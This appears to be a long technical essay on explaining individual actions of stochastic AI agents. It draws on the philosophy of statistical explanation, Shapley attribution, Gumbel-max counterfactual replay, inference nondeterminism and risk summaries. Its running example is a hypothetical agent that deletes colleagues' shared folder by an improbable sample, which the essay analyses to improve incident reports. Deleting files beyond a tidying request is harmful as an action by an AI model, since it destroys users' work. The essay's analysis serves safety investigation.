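Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, accepts most of Jeffrey's and Salmon's criticisms but still holds that an explanation must make its event probable. Salmon, in his later history of the debate, *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, traces this requirement to the idea that explaining an event means showing that it had to happen. On that view, a high probability comes close to necessity, so the higher the probability, the better the explanation. By that standard, a probability of 0.0008 explains almost nothing about why an action was taken.

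### Railton's account

Railton set out what an explanation of an improbable event could look like. His example is a single nucleus of uranium-238 that emits an alpha particle during a short interval. Such nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so the event is extremely unlikely. The particle has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts and faces a barrier of 24.2 million, which classical physics says it can't cross. Quantum mechanics gives it a small probability of getting through. The explanation has four steps:

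1. Derive a law from the theory: every undisturbed nucleus of this kind has a certain probability of decaying in an interval of this length.
2. State that this nucleus was of that kind and that nothing disturbed it.
3. Deduce that it had that probability of decaying.
4. Add that it did decay.

In the folder example, the first step describes how the trained network, the softmax and the sampler's settings turn inputs into action probabilities. The second gives the folder's name, its dates and the user's instructions. The third derives the probability of deleting the folder, 0.0008, and the fourth records that the agent deleted it. Attribution can fill in the first three steps, while the fourth comes from the agent's action log.

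Railton admits that this doesn't show why the decay had to happen, but says that nothing made it necessary. Anyone who wants a sufficient reason for the outcome is asking for "chances without chance". The fourth step is still needed to explain later events. We can derive that colleagues lost their files from the deletion, but not from its probability of 0.0008.

An explanation of this kind also has to be true. Suppose the agent's probability of deletion, averaged over all the folders it visits, is 0.0001, but one folder's features raise it to 0.0008. An incident report that gave 0.0001 as the probability for that folder would be wrong. Hempel told people to use the narrowest class they knew of in such cases, which made the correctness of an explanation depend on what they knew. On Railton's account, the report has a false premise regardless of what anyone knew.

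### Deleting rather than archiving

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. He distinguishes a plain question, such as "Why did the agent delete the folder?", from a contrastive one, such as "Why did it delete the folder rather than archive it?" The plain question has many correct answers, including the request to tidy the drive, the folder's date and a sampler that can select improbable actions.

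An explanation of why one action was taken rather than another must cite something in the actual history that would have been missing if the alternative had happened. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him. His fondness for good philosophy and plenty of trains doesn't explain the choice, because it would also have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. When the outcome is a matter of chance, no such difference exists. For example, if an agent had happened to sample the action of archiving a folder instead, the same folder, instructions and logits would have come before it.

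Lewis says this holds whatever the probabilities are. So we also can't explain why the agent archived a folder rather than deleting it on an ordinary day, when archiving was about 1,100 times as likely, though many people would take that figure as the explanation.

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this an untenable compromise and argues that if chance events can have explanations, so can contrasts between them. As Sober reports it, a fact X is relevant to why E happened rather than A when

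$$\Pr(E \mid X, B, E \text{ or } A) \neq \Pr(E \mid B, E \text{ or } A)$$

where B stands for background assumptions. In words, we take for granted that one of the two happened and ask whether X changes the probability that it was E. Given that the agent either deleted or archived the folder, the probability that it deleted it is 0.00091 with the date visible and 0.00012 with the date blanked out. The date is therefore relevant to the contrast.

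Under a softmax policy, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their logits. If we test a feature by blanking it out, the feature meets Hitchcock's condition exactly when blanking it out changes that difference. Attributing the logit difference to features therefore measures what Hitchcock considers relevant to a contrastive question.

Sober objects that being relevant to an outcome isn't enough to explain it. The date shifted the odds towards deletion but left archiving far more likely, and a coin's bias towards tails doesn't explain why it landed heads rather than tails. In Sober's view, explaining why E happened rather than A means citing causes of E, and of A's failure to happen, that make E more probable than A. On this view, the logits can explain why the agent archived a folder rather than deleting it, contrary to Lewis, but not why it deleted a folder rather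 than archiving it. They can also explain why it deleted the folder rather than, say, printing it, which it had no way of doing, though few people would need that explained.

Hitchcock and Sober agree that the date made deletion more likely relative to archiving, and that archiving was still more likely overall. An incident report can include both facts without a decision about which one explains the deletion.

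### Do larger probabilities explain better?

Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, takes a position between Hempel's and Jeffrey's, holding that improbable events can be explained but that a larger probability gives a better explanation. Strevens argues that the way physicists explain things in statistical physics supports this. On this view, the same logits would give a good explanation when the agent archives and a poor one when it deletes.

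In *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, Woodward (2025) rejects both this view and the egalitarian view that all probabilities explain equally well. If only high probabilities explained, quantum mechanics would explain less about a system where it correctly predicts a probability of 0.5 than about one where it correctly predicts 0.8, even though it shows equally well what each probability depends on. Similarly, if a second agent deletes such folders with probability 0.6, its deletions are less surprising, but engineers don't necessarily understand the agent any better.

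Separately, large probabilities do matter as evidence. Suppose investigators can't see the logits and think there is a 1% chance that the agent misreads this folder's name, in which case it would delete the folder with probability 0.6. Otherwise, the probability of deletion is 0.0008. After one deletion, the chance that it misreads the name rises to about 88%. So before anyone attributes a harmful action to bad luck, they should check that it was improbable, which they can do directly if they have access to the logits.

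Woodward himself thinks that statistical theories explain the probabilities of outcomes and never the individual outcomes. An explanation has to identify what the outcome depended on, and a deletion can happen or fail to happen at almost any probability. However, a cause that works only some of the time can still explain a single event. In the philosophers' example, the disease paresis affects only people with untreated syphilis, and only about a quarter of them. If Jones has paresis, syphilis explains it because he wouldn't have developed it otherwise. If something else could also cause paresis, so that his probability of developing it was 0.1 without syphilis and 0.35 with it, we couldn't tell whether syphilis caused his.

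The date is like the second version of the example. Without it, the agent could still have deleted the folder, with a probability of 0.0001, so we can't say from the probabilities alone that the date made the difference this time. The sampler's settings are like the first version. If top-k truncation with k = 2 had been switched on, the probability of deletion would have been exactly zero. On Woodward's account, the lack of a cut-off therefore helps to explain this particular deletion, whereas the date may or may not. But the lack of a cut-off doesn't explain why the deletion happened on this occasion and not on one of the many others when there was no cut-off.

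### The unexplained remainder

Shapley values make it possible to put a number on what is left over. As Beechey and colleagues define them for an action's probability, the features' contributions add up to that probability minus a baseline, which is the agent's average probability of taking the action. With the averages above, they add up to 0.0008 − 0.0001 = 0.0007. If we write the event itself as 1 when the agent deletes the folder and 0 when it doesn't, then

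$$1 = \underbrace{0.0001}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{0.0007}_{\text{features}} + \underbrace{0.9992}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The remainder is always 1 minus the probability of the action taken, so it would be 0.12 for archiving and 0.88 for asking.

It would be a mistake to look for the missing 0.9992 in the input. When the agent doesn't delete the folder, the event is 0 and the remainder is −0.0008. Over many draws from the same state, the remainder averages

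$$0.0008 \times 0.9992 + 0.9992 \times (-0.0008) = 0$$

The same is true in every state. No feature of the input can predict whether the remainder will be positive or negative, because any feature that did so would already have changed the probability.

Charts can hide the remainder, much as a rescaled saliency map hides how improbable an action was. If the date accounts for 0.0005 of a 0.0007 rise in the probability of the deletion, software that rescales contributions to 100% would show the date at 71%. That is the date's share of the rise, not the share of the deletion that it explains.

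The size of the remainder also depends on the scale. If an analyst applies Shapley values to the logarithm of the same probabilities, the features contribute ln 8, or 2.08. The distance from the baseline to certainty is 9.21, so the remainder is 7.13, which is the surprise of the deletion. The features now cover 23% of the distance, compared with 0.07% on the probability scale. A claim about how much of an action the features "explain" therefore means little without a scale.

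### Differences and ratios

On the ratio scale, the features made deletion eight times as likely. The table compares this case with three invented ones.

| Baseline | Probability with the features | Difference | Ratio | Extra deletions per million such folders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 | 8 | 700 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.000000008 | 0.000000007 | 8 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 8 | 700,000 |
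| 0.5 | 0.5007 | 0.0007 | 1.0014 | 700 |

The difference is more useful than the ratio for judging how much damage the features do. In each of the first three rows, the feature makes the agent eight times as likely to delete files, but the extra deletions range from practically none to most of the drive.

The ratio is a better guide than the difference to what sets these folders apart. The features cause the same number of extra deletions in the first and last rows. Returning the probability to the baseline would prevent seven out of eight deletions in the first row, but in the last row the agent would still delete half of all folders, so the features are a minor part of the problem there. Someone who saw only the difference of 0.0007 might dismiss the date in the first row as irrelevant, although it is one of the first things to investigate.

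Ratios are also sensitive to errors in a small baseline. If the true average were 0.00005, the ratio would double to 16, while the difference would only rise to 0.00075. Nor are ratios very informative for common actions. An action with a baseline of 0.88 can't become more than 1.14 times as likely, even if the features make it certain. A fair statement about the deletion would give both its probability, 0.0008, and the comparison, eight times the agent's average.

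### The seed objection

Most computers produce pseudo-random numbers, although we have so far treated the draw as a matter of chance. A formula generates these numbers from a starting value called the seed, and anyone who knows the seed and how many numbers the program has already used can calculate the next one. If the next number was 0.9995, the agent had to delete the folder. Lewis's contrastive question then has an answer after all, because archiving would have required a different number.

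Railton's account seems to face a problem here, since he insists that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance". In his example, 99% of patients with infectious mononucleosis have swollen lymph glands. If some hidden condition determines which patients are the exceptions, the 99% only summarizes how common that condition is. Similarly, one could say that about one seed in 1,250 leads to deletion and that 0.0008 is merely the proportion of such seeds.

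Some philosophers don't accept such a strict view of chance. Emery (2012), in *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, argues against reserving the word for worlds with indeterministic fundamental laws, and Woodward follows common practice in using coins and roulette wheels as examples. Railton's complaint is about probabilities that play no part in bringing events about, such as the 99% figure, which does nothing inside a patient. But the agent's computer calculates 0.0008 and uses it to set how much of the interval from 0 to 1 is assigned to deletion, so the probability is part of the mechanism even if the draw is deterministic.

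Naming the seed identifies a cause of the deletion, but it doesn't explain the agent's dispositions, meaning how it tends to act across folders and occasions. The number 0.9995 led to deletion only because the programmer listed deletion last. If the list had begun with deletion, followed by archiving and asking, the same number would have made the agent ask the owner, with all three probabilities unchanged.

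Knowing the seed also doesn't help prevent another deletion. Banning that seed would change this run, but the agent would be just as likely to delete the folder with a new one. Lowering the logit for deletion, or excluding improbable actions from sampling, would reduce the overall risk across seeds.

Sober describes a similar trade-off using 1,000 balls drawn from an urn. A deterministic account can explain every draw, including why each ball was green rather than red, but may need a separate physical story for each one. The proportions of colors in the urn explain fewer of these contrasts but cover all the draws at once. For the agent, a list of seeds would explain each deletion separately, while the logits would explain how often deletions happen.

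Recording the seed is still useful because investigators can use it to replay the draw under changed conditions. The random number generator can also be at fault. If the agent deleted such folders once in every 100 runs when its sampler was supposed to use a probability of 0.0008, investigators would have good reason to examine the generator and the code that uses it.

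## What would the agent have done with the same random draw?

To replay a draw under changed conditions, an investigator has to separate the random part of a decision from everything else. We can do this by writing the sampler as a function with two inputs,

$$a = f(p, u)$$

where $p$ is the action distribution and $u$ is the noise, meaning all the randomness that goes into the choice. The function itself involves no chance, so the same $p$ and $u$ always give the same action. For the agent on the shared drive, $u$ is one number between 0 and 1, and $f$ looks up which action's stretch of the line contains it. An investigator can then change the folder's date, let the network compute a new $p$, and apply $f$ to the new $p$ and the old $u$.

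A description of this kind is a structural causal model. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) defines such a model as a set of independent noise variables and a set of functions, each of which computes one variable from its causes and its own noise. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model with two such functions, the network and the sampler, repeated for every token.

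A Gaussian policy already has this form, with $\xi$ as the noise. If a different road marking had moved the car's mean steering angle from 2 degrees to −1, the same noise would have produced 0.8 degrees instead of 3.8.

### Fresh noise and original noise

One way to study the effect of an input is to change it and draw new noise. This is called an intervention, and it shows how often each action would follow. With the date blanked out, the agent deletes the folder about once in 9,200 runs. This is a forecast about such folders in general, not about the occasion when the agent deleted one.

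A counterfactual is about that occasion, so it keeps the original noise. Working one out takes three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction:

1. Establish what the noise was, from a log or from what happened.
2. Change the input, or some other part of the system.
3. Run the system again with the noise from the first step.

The random number was 0.9995 when the agent deleted the folder. With the date blanked out, the stretch for deleting starts at 0.9999 instead of 0.9992, so 0.9995 falls in the stretch for asking, and the agent would have asked the owner. We can tell that the date made the difference this time only because the draw was recorded. The probabilities alone wouldn't be enough, since with a draw of 0.99995 the agent would have deleted the folder with or without the date.

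Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with a language model that generates the answer that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. Suppose we replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue. With fresh noise, the continuation might be a thank-you to the user for asking. With the original noise, it might be that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the first answer.

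### Two samplers with the same probabilities

The probabilities may not determine what the agent would have done with the same random draw unless we also have a log of the noise and know how the sampler uses it. Suppose the agent reaches another folder, where the probability of archiving is 0.5, of asking the owner 0.3 and of deleting 0.2. It asks. If the user's instructions had mentioned that the drive was nearly full, the probabilities would have been 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35. We can't tell from these probabilities alone whether the agent would still have asked.

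| Action | Original probability | Original interval | New probability | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Ask | 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.10 to 0.65 |
| Delete | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 to 1 |

If the random number was 0.7, the agent would have deleted the folder instead of asking, even though the change made asking 1.83 times as likely and deleting only 1.75 times as likely. Archiving lost most of its range of numbers, so the ranges for asking and deleting now start lower. If we know only that the agent asked, its number could have been anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, and half of that range now leads to deletion. If the programmer had listed asking first or last, the agent would have asked again whatever the number was.

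Oberst and Sontag give a similar example with four outcomes. Swapping two of them in the list changes the counterfactual, and under one of the two orders, the counterfactual outcome is one that the change to the input made less likely. Every order gives the same frequencies before and after any change to the input, so nobody can tell which order is in use from data on outcomes, however much they have. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. It is a serious obstacle in medicine, because nobody can inspect the mechanism that decided whether a patient survived. With a software agent, an investigator may be able to find the order by reading the sampler's code.

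### The Gumbel-max rule

Another sampler gives every action its own noise. It draws a separate number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each action, converts it to $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$, and chooses the action with the highest total:

$$a = \arg\max_i\,(\ln p_i + g_i)$$

The converted numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, hence the name "Gumbel-max". The sampler can use the logits divided by the temperature in place of $\ln p_i$, since the two differ by the same constant for every action.

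The rule chooses each action with exactly the right probability. The chance that action $i$'s total is below $x$ is $\exp(-p_i e^{-x})$, and the chance that all the other totals are below $x$ is $\exp(-(1-p_i)e^{-x})$. Multiplying the density of the first by the second and adding up over all values of $x$ gives the probability that action $i$ wins:

$$\int p_i\, e^{-x} \exp(-e^{-x})\,dx = p_i$$

The next table applies the rule to the second folder, with 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 as the random numbers.

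| Action | Random number | Gumbel noise | Original total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.4 | 0.09 | −0.61 | −2.22 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Delete | 0.6 | 0.67 | −0.94 | −0.38 |

Asking wins both times, and any other noise that made asking win originally would have made it win again. The reason is a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Suppose the agent took action $i$ under the probabilities $p$, and consider new probabilities $p'$. If

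$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \geq \frac{p'_j}{p_j}$$

then the counterfactual action can't be $j$. In other words, the agent switches to another action only if the change favours that action over the one it took. If the inequality holds for every $j$, the agent repeats its action.

The proof takes two lines. Action $i$ won originally, and a switch to $j$ would require $j$ to beat it with the same noise:

$$\ln p_i + g_i > \ln p_j + g_j, \qquad \ln p'_j + g_j > \ln p'_i + g_i$$

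Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves $\ln(p'_j/p_j) > \ln(p'_i/p_i)$, which contradicts the condition. For a softmax policy at a fixed temperature, the agent can therefore switch from $i$ to $j$ only if the change raised the logit of $j$ relative to that of $i$.

### The deleted folder under each sampler

Suppose nobody recorded the random number when the agent deleted the first folder. Given that it deleted the folder when the date was visible, we can still calculate what it might have done without the date.

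| Assumption | Archive | Ask | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.01% |
| Original noise, intervals in the order archive, ask, delete | 0% | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| Original noise, Gumbel-max | 76.2% | 10.3% | 13.5% |

If the date is removed and the original noise is kept, both samplers give an 86.5% chance that the agent would not have deleted the folder. No other sampler could give a lower chance, because the agent deletes the folder in 0.0008 of all draws with the date and 0.00011 without it, so at most 0.00011 of all draws can lead to deletion in both cases. The samplers disagree about what the agent would have done instead, and the probabilities don't determine which sampler is right.

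Someone writing an incident report could therefore state, even without a log, that the date very probably made the difference. They would need to know how the sampler works to state that the agent would have asked the owner.

### How far stability can be trusted

Counterfactual stability seems reasonable, but it is an assumption about the mechanism. If the deployed code uses intervals, as in the first example, the agent would have deleted the second folder at 0.7, however odd that seems. Haugh and Singal (2023), cited by Chatzi and colleagues, argue that the assumption needs support from knowledge of the application and that it sometimes permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

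In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) defend the Gumbel-max rule mainly by precedent. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people choose by adding noise to the appeal of each option and taking the highest, and later research on decision-making built on that model. Ravfogel and colleagues show that such a process matches a softmax only if the noise is Gumbel-distributed. This justifies using Gumbel noise if the sampler adds noise to each option's score and takes the highest, but a programmer can write a sampler that works differently.

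Truncation can break stability even in a sampler that uses Gumbel-max. Suppose that, on the second folder, the agent keeps only the two most probable actions. Originally these are archiving and asking, so deletion can't be chosen, however large its noise is. Under the new probabilities they are asking and deleting, so deletion may now be chosen because of noise that had no effect before. If deletion's random number was 0.95 and the other two were as in the table, its new total is 1.92, against 0.90 for asking. Given that the agent originally asked, the chance that it switches to deleting is about 19%, even though the network's probabilities moved in favour of asking. Ravfogel and colleagues treat truncation as part of the network's computation. On that view, deletion's probability rose from zero, so the switch doesn't violate the stability condition.

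A counterfactual also inherits the errors of whatever model produces the new probabilities. Oberst and Sontag showed this with 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, where the noise was in the patients' responses to treatment. They trained a treatment policy on records that omitted blood sugar and diabetes. The new policy was worse than the existing one, but two standard evaluation methods rated it better, and the counterfactuals were just as optimistic. Although the counterfactuals didn't correct the model's mistake, they could be matched to individual patients, so a reviewer could see which records to check. These included the 10% who had died but would supposedly have lived under the new policy. One such patient's record showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while blood sugar was dangerously low.

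### Replaying a language model

For language models, Chatzi and colleagues built a Gumbel-max sampler that stores the state of the random number generator before every token. The state is only a few integers and is enough to recreate the noise, which would otherwise require storing one number for each token in the vocabulary at every step. Reusing the seed isn't sufficient, because if an investigator changes a word halfway through an answer and restarts from the seed, the next token gets the noise used for the answer's first token.

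They tested the sampler on two small models with public weights, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Each model answered 2,000 questions. They replaced one token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half, then regenerated the rest. Reusing the noise kept the new text closer to the original than fresh noise did at every temperature tested. The same was true with top-k and top-p truncation, where the guarantee does not hold. In a further test on Llama, an interval sampler also did better than fresh noise, but not as well as Gumbel-max.

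Even with the same noise, a small edit can have large effects. Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds treasure and ends up alone. When the researchers renamed her Maeve and reused the noise, the story began the same way, but the captain was reunited with her lost love. Since the noise was the same, the new name must have caused the difference by changing the probabilities.

Chatzi and colleagues also used the sampler to look for bias. They had the models generate census records, then changed one attribute at a time, such as sex, while reusing the same noise. Among the 114 people Llama generated, most men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. The generated men and women had the same median income, so comparing the two groups would have missed this. For Ministral, changing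 Asian Americans to Black or African American moved their occupations from science and engineering towards the humanities. Enough runs with fresh noise could also reveal the average effect, but reusing the noise removes much of the random variation from each comparison.

Often nobody has stored the generator's state, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from the text. For each position, their algorithm draws a plausible winning total for the token that appeared, then draws noise for all other tokens on condition that their totals stay below it. This assumes that the text came from a Gumbel-max sampler. Each run gives one of many possible sets of noise, so repeated runs can produce different counterfactuals.

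One study held the random draw fixed to find what a given text would have been if an edited version of the model had written it. One edit used MEMIT, a method for changing single facts, to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL. When the models continued Wikipedia sentences that were not specifically about the Louvre, the original and counterfactual texts differed by an edit distance of 10–15%. The other techniques tested, including instruction tuning, had larger side effects. For 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactuals moved it to Rome and the rest left it in Paris. Unrelated details also changed, and in one example the museum's founder went from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

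Some of this difference may have a cause other than the edit's effect on unrelated knowledge. The noise is tied to a token's position in the text, so if the new text gains a word early on, every later word is sampled with noise originally used for a neighbouring word. From then on, the two texts can diverge even where the models would agree.

### When the same token means something else

The same token can stand for different actions in different contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to face the animal. Reusing the noise for each token favours option 2 again, even though the agent was cautious with the bear. Similarly, if the agent on the shared drive answers "3" to delete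 a folder, and "3" means "archive" in another menu, a token-level counterfactual would favour archiving only because the number is the same.

The alternative method describes each action by a feature that keeps its meaning across situations, such as whether the action is cautious. It infers the noise behind the observed feature, works out what value the feature would take in the new situation given the same noise, and gives more weight to actions that fit that value. It needs only samples from the model, so it works without access to the logits.

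In one test, Pona and colleagues altered GPT2-XL to steer 250 biographies from male to female subjects. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with the token-level method. In another, they replaced the last token of a prompt and compared the emotion of the continuations, which changed in 2% of cases with their method and in 32% with the token-level method. When another language model chose the features, the emotion figures rose to 27% and 54%.

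The method that did better in these results was designed to preserve the features that the test measures. The results don't show that it predicts more accurately what a deployed agent would have done, because it bypasses the sampler's noise by design. If the agent's code would have produced "3" again, the token-level counterfactual correctly predicts what would have happened, even if "3" now means something else. The abstract version is better suited to questions about an agent's tendencies, such as whether it would have been as cautious with a lion. But it requires many samples, and someone has to decide which features matter.

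### What to record

An exact replay needs more than the seed and the prompt. A useful log for each decision would contain:

- the complete input, token by token, including any results returned by other software
- the exact version of the network
- the sampler's code and settings, including the order in which it lists the actions and applies temperature and truncation
- the state of the random number generator before the draw
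- the logits, and the action or token that the sampler chose
- the type and number of processors, the numerical precision, the software versions and the number of requests processed together.

The logits let an investigator replay the draw without running the network again. A changed input does require a new run, and the last item matters then because the network may return slightly different logits for the same input on different equipment. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions that a new graphics processor (GPU), driver or software library can affect results even when the seed is fixed.

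### Why identical settings can give different outputs

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ should leave 0.1, but on a computer it leaves 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. A language model adds a huge number of values, and the order can depend on the hardware and on how the software divides the work.

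In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's answers vary with hardware and batch size (the number of requests processed together) under greedy decoding, which should leave nothing to chance. They ran four models under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. With one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, over 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point between configurations when the calculations used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With the more precise 32-bit format FP32, only 2.2% diverged.

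On a harder set of problems, that model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. That set has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the accuracy by 3.3 points. The length of its answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

Small errors matter most when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. Small errors can also change the result of sampling with a stored random number. If an interval sampler lists "know" first and "have" second, the boundary between them moves by about three percentage points, so about three draws in a hundred switch from "know" to "have".

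The deployed system's load can have the same effect. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,000 requests with the same prompt to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

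Thinking Machines attributes such differences mainly to the way servers group requests into batches. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the system, which a user who repeats a request cannot control. Batch size affects the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Many people, including Yuan and colleagues, instead attribute the differences to parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines disagrees because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication returns exactly the same result each time.

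The company rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected their results, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the network's weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32. This kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than using 32 bits for both.

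Rounding can easily change the result of replaying a rare action. At a draw of 0.9995, the agent deletes the first folder only if deletion has a probability of at least 0.0005. If a different batch size changed the rounding and lowered that probability from 0.0008 to 0.0004, the agent would ask the owner instead, even with the date still visible. An investigator should therefore first replay the decision with nothing changed. If the agent doesn't delete the folder again, the investigator can't yet attribute a different action to blanking out the date.

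## When does explaining the average or likeliest action mislead?

A replay covers one decision at a time and needs a detailed log. To describe how a robot controller or a game player behaves in general, people often reduce its action distribution to a single action, usually the mean for numerical actions and the mode for a choice between options. This summary works if nearly all the probability lies close to that action, or if the agent always takes it. Otherwise it can hide the actions that matter most for safety.

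### Steering into the obstacle

Suppose a car approaches a crate in the middle of its lane. Its policy steers about 10 degrees left half the time and about 10 degrees right the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 degree around each. Any angle between −5 and 5 degrees hits the crate. The mean action, 0 degrees, would therefore hit it, but the chance of sampling an angle that does is only about 3 in 10 million.

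Attributing the mean misleads in two ways here. First, without the crate the car would drive straight ahead, so removing the crate leaves the mean at 0. The crate gets a score of zero even though it is the only reason the car swerves. Second, suppose a parked van on the right raises the probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.8 but doesn't change how sharply the car turns. The mean moves to 6 degrees left, which looks like a moderate turn, but the car almost never steers at that angle.

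The mode is a better summary because it points to one side of the crate. But when the two peaks are almost equally high, a tiny change to the input can flip the mode to the other side while the distribution hardly changes. It is more informative to report the probability of each side and the typical angle on that side, and to explain these separately.

A policy that outputs a single bell curve can't represent this behaviour. The bell curve with the same mean and overall spread peaks at 0 degrees and would hit the crate 38% of the time. Policies with several peaks need a richer form, such as a mixture of bell curves or a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, train a diffusion policy on ten simulated control tasks. When they deploy it, the agent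 picks the candidate action with the highest predicted reward. That action may not be the mean or the mode of the policy's distribution, so neither is a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

### The same mean with different risks

With a single bell curve, the mean is at least an action that the agent often comes close to, but it leaves out the width of the curve. Suppose a controller's action is unsafe whenever it exceeds a limit $c$. If the mean in state $s$ is $\mu(s)$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma(s)$, the limit lies

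$$z = \frac{c-\mu(s)}{\sigma(s)}$$

standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of an unsafe action is

$$P(a > c \mid s) = 1-\Phi(z)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below $z$. The table shows three states with a limit of 1.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Margin $z$ | Probability of an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | about 8 in $10^{24}$ |
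| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | about 2.3 in 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million |

The first two states have the same mean, so when the target is the mean, a feature that accounts for the whole difference between them scores zero. The mean is more misleading for the last two states, because it ranks their risk in the wrong order. The third state's mean is halfway to the limit, yet the second state is about 80,000 times as risky.

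(The figure for the first state is smaller than most computers can reproduce. The Box–Muller method, a common way to generate bell-curve noise, can't return a value beyond about 8.6 standard deviations if it starts from 53-bit random numbers. With that sampler, the real probability would be zero.)

According to *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (2018), the variance is commonly learned along with the rest of the policy, and it can depend on the state just as the mean does. The state whose mean is closest to the limit may therefore not be the riskiest. It always would be if the standard deviation were the same in every state, as Beechey and colleagues assume when they explain the mean.

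### Attributing the risk itself

An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the probability of an unsafe action as the explanatory target. When a feature $x$ changes slightly, that probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x}=\frac{\varphi(z)}{\sigma}\left(\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial x}+z\,\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial x}\right)$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$. An attribution of the mean keeps only the first term in the parentheses. The second term shows what it misses: at a margin of 2, widening the curve by a small amount adds twice as much risk as shifting it by the same amount, and at a margin of 10 it adds ten times as much. The rarer the unsafe action, the more the standard deviation matters relative to the mean.

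The factor in front becomes tiny far out in the tail, so this gradient shrinks for rare actions, as it does under a softmax. The logarithm of the probability and the margin $z$ avoid this. Suppose a wet-road sensor raises the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaves the mean at 0. The sensor's score is 0 when explaining the mean, 0.023 when explaining the probability and 49 when explaining the logarithm of the probability. The sensor lowers the margin by 8.

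Reading the standard deviation from the network takes no extra work, but the rest of the calculation needs some care:

- Someone has to define the limit. It may depend on the state, since an angle that is safe on an empty road may not be safe beside a cyclist.
- If the controller squashes its actions into the range from −1 to 1, the limit has to be converted back. With the hyperbolic tangent, a limit of 0.9 after squashing corresponds to 1.47 before it.
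- Shapley values average over states that match the known features, and the analyst should average the risk itself. If half of those states have a standard deviation of 0.1 and half 0.5, the average risk is 0.011. Averaging the standard deviations first gives 0.3 and a risk of 0.0004, more than 25 times too low.

This approach also assumes we can recognise an unsafe action when the agent takes it. Often an action is harmless in itself but leads to a collision several steps later, and then the analyst also needs a model of the environment.

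### The second-best action

Suppose a climbing game's policy moves out of the way of a falling object with probability 0.51 and stays put with probability 0.49. A greedy summary, which shows only the most likely action, shows an agent that always moves. The summary would be the same if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, so readers can't tell from it whether the agent is hit by almost half of all falling objects or by 1 in 100.

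Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured how much this omission matters in three small games. Model checking calculates the probability of an event from a complete model of the system, without relying on a sample of runs. Their method starts from the initial state, asks the policy for its action probabilities and adds every state that any action with a non-zero probability can lead to. It repeats this for each new state. The probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

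$$P(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,T(s,a,s')$$

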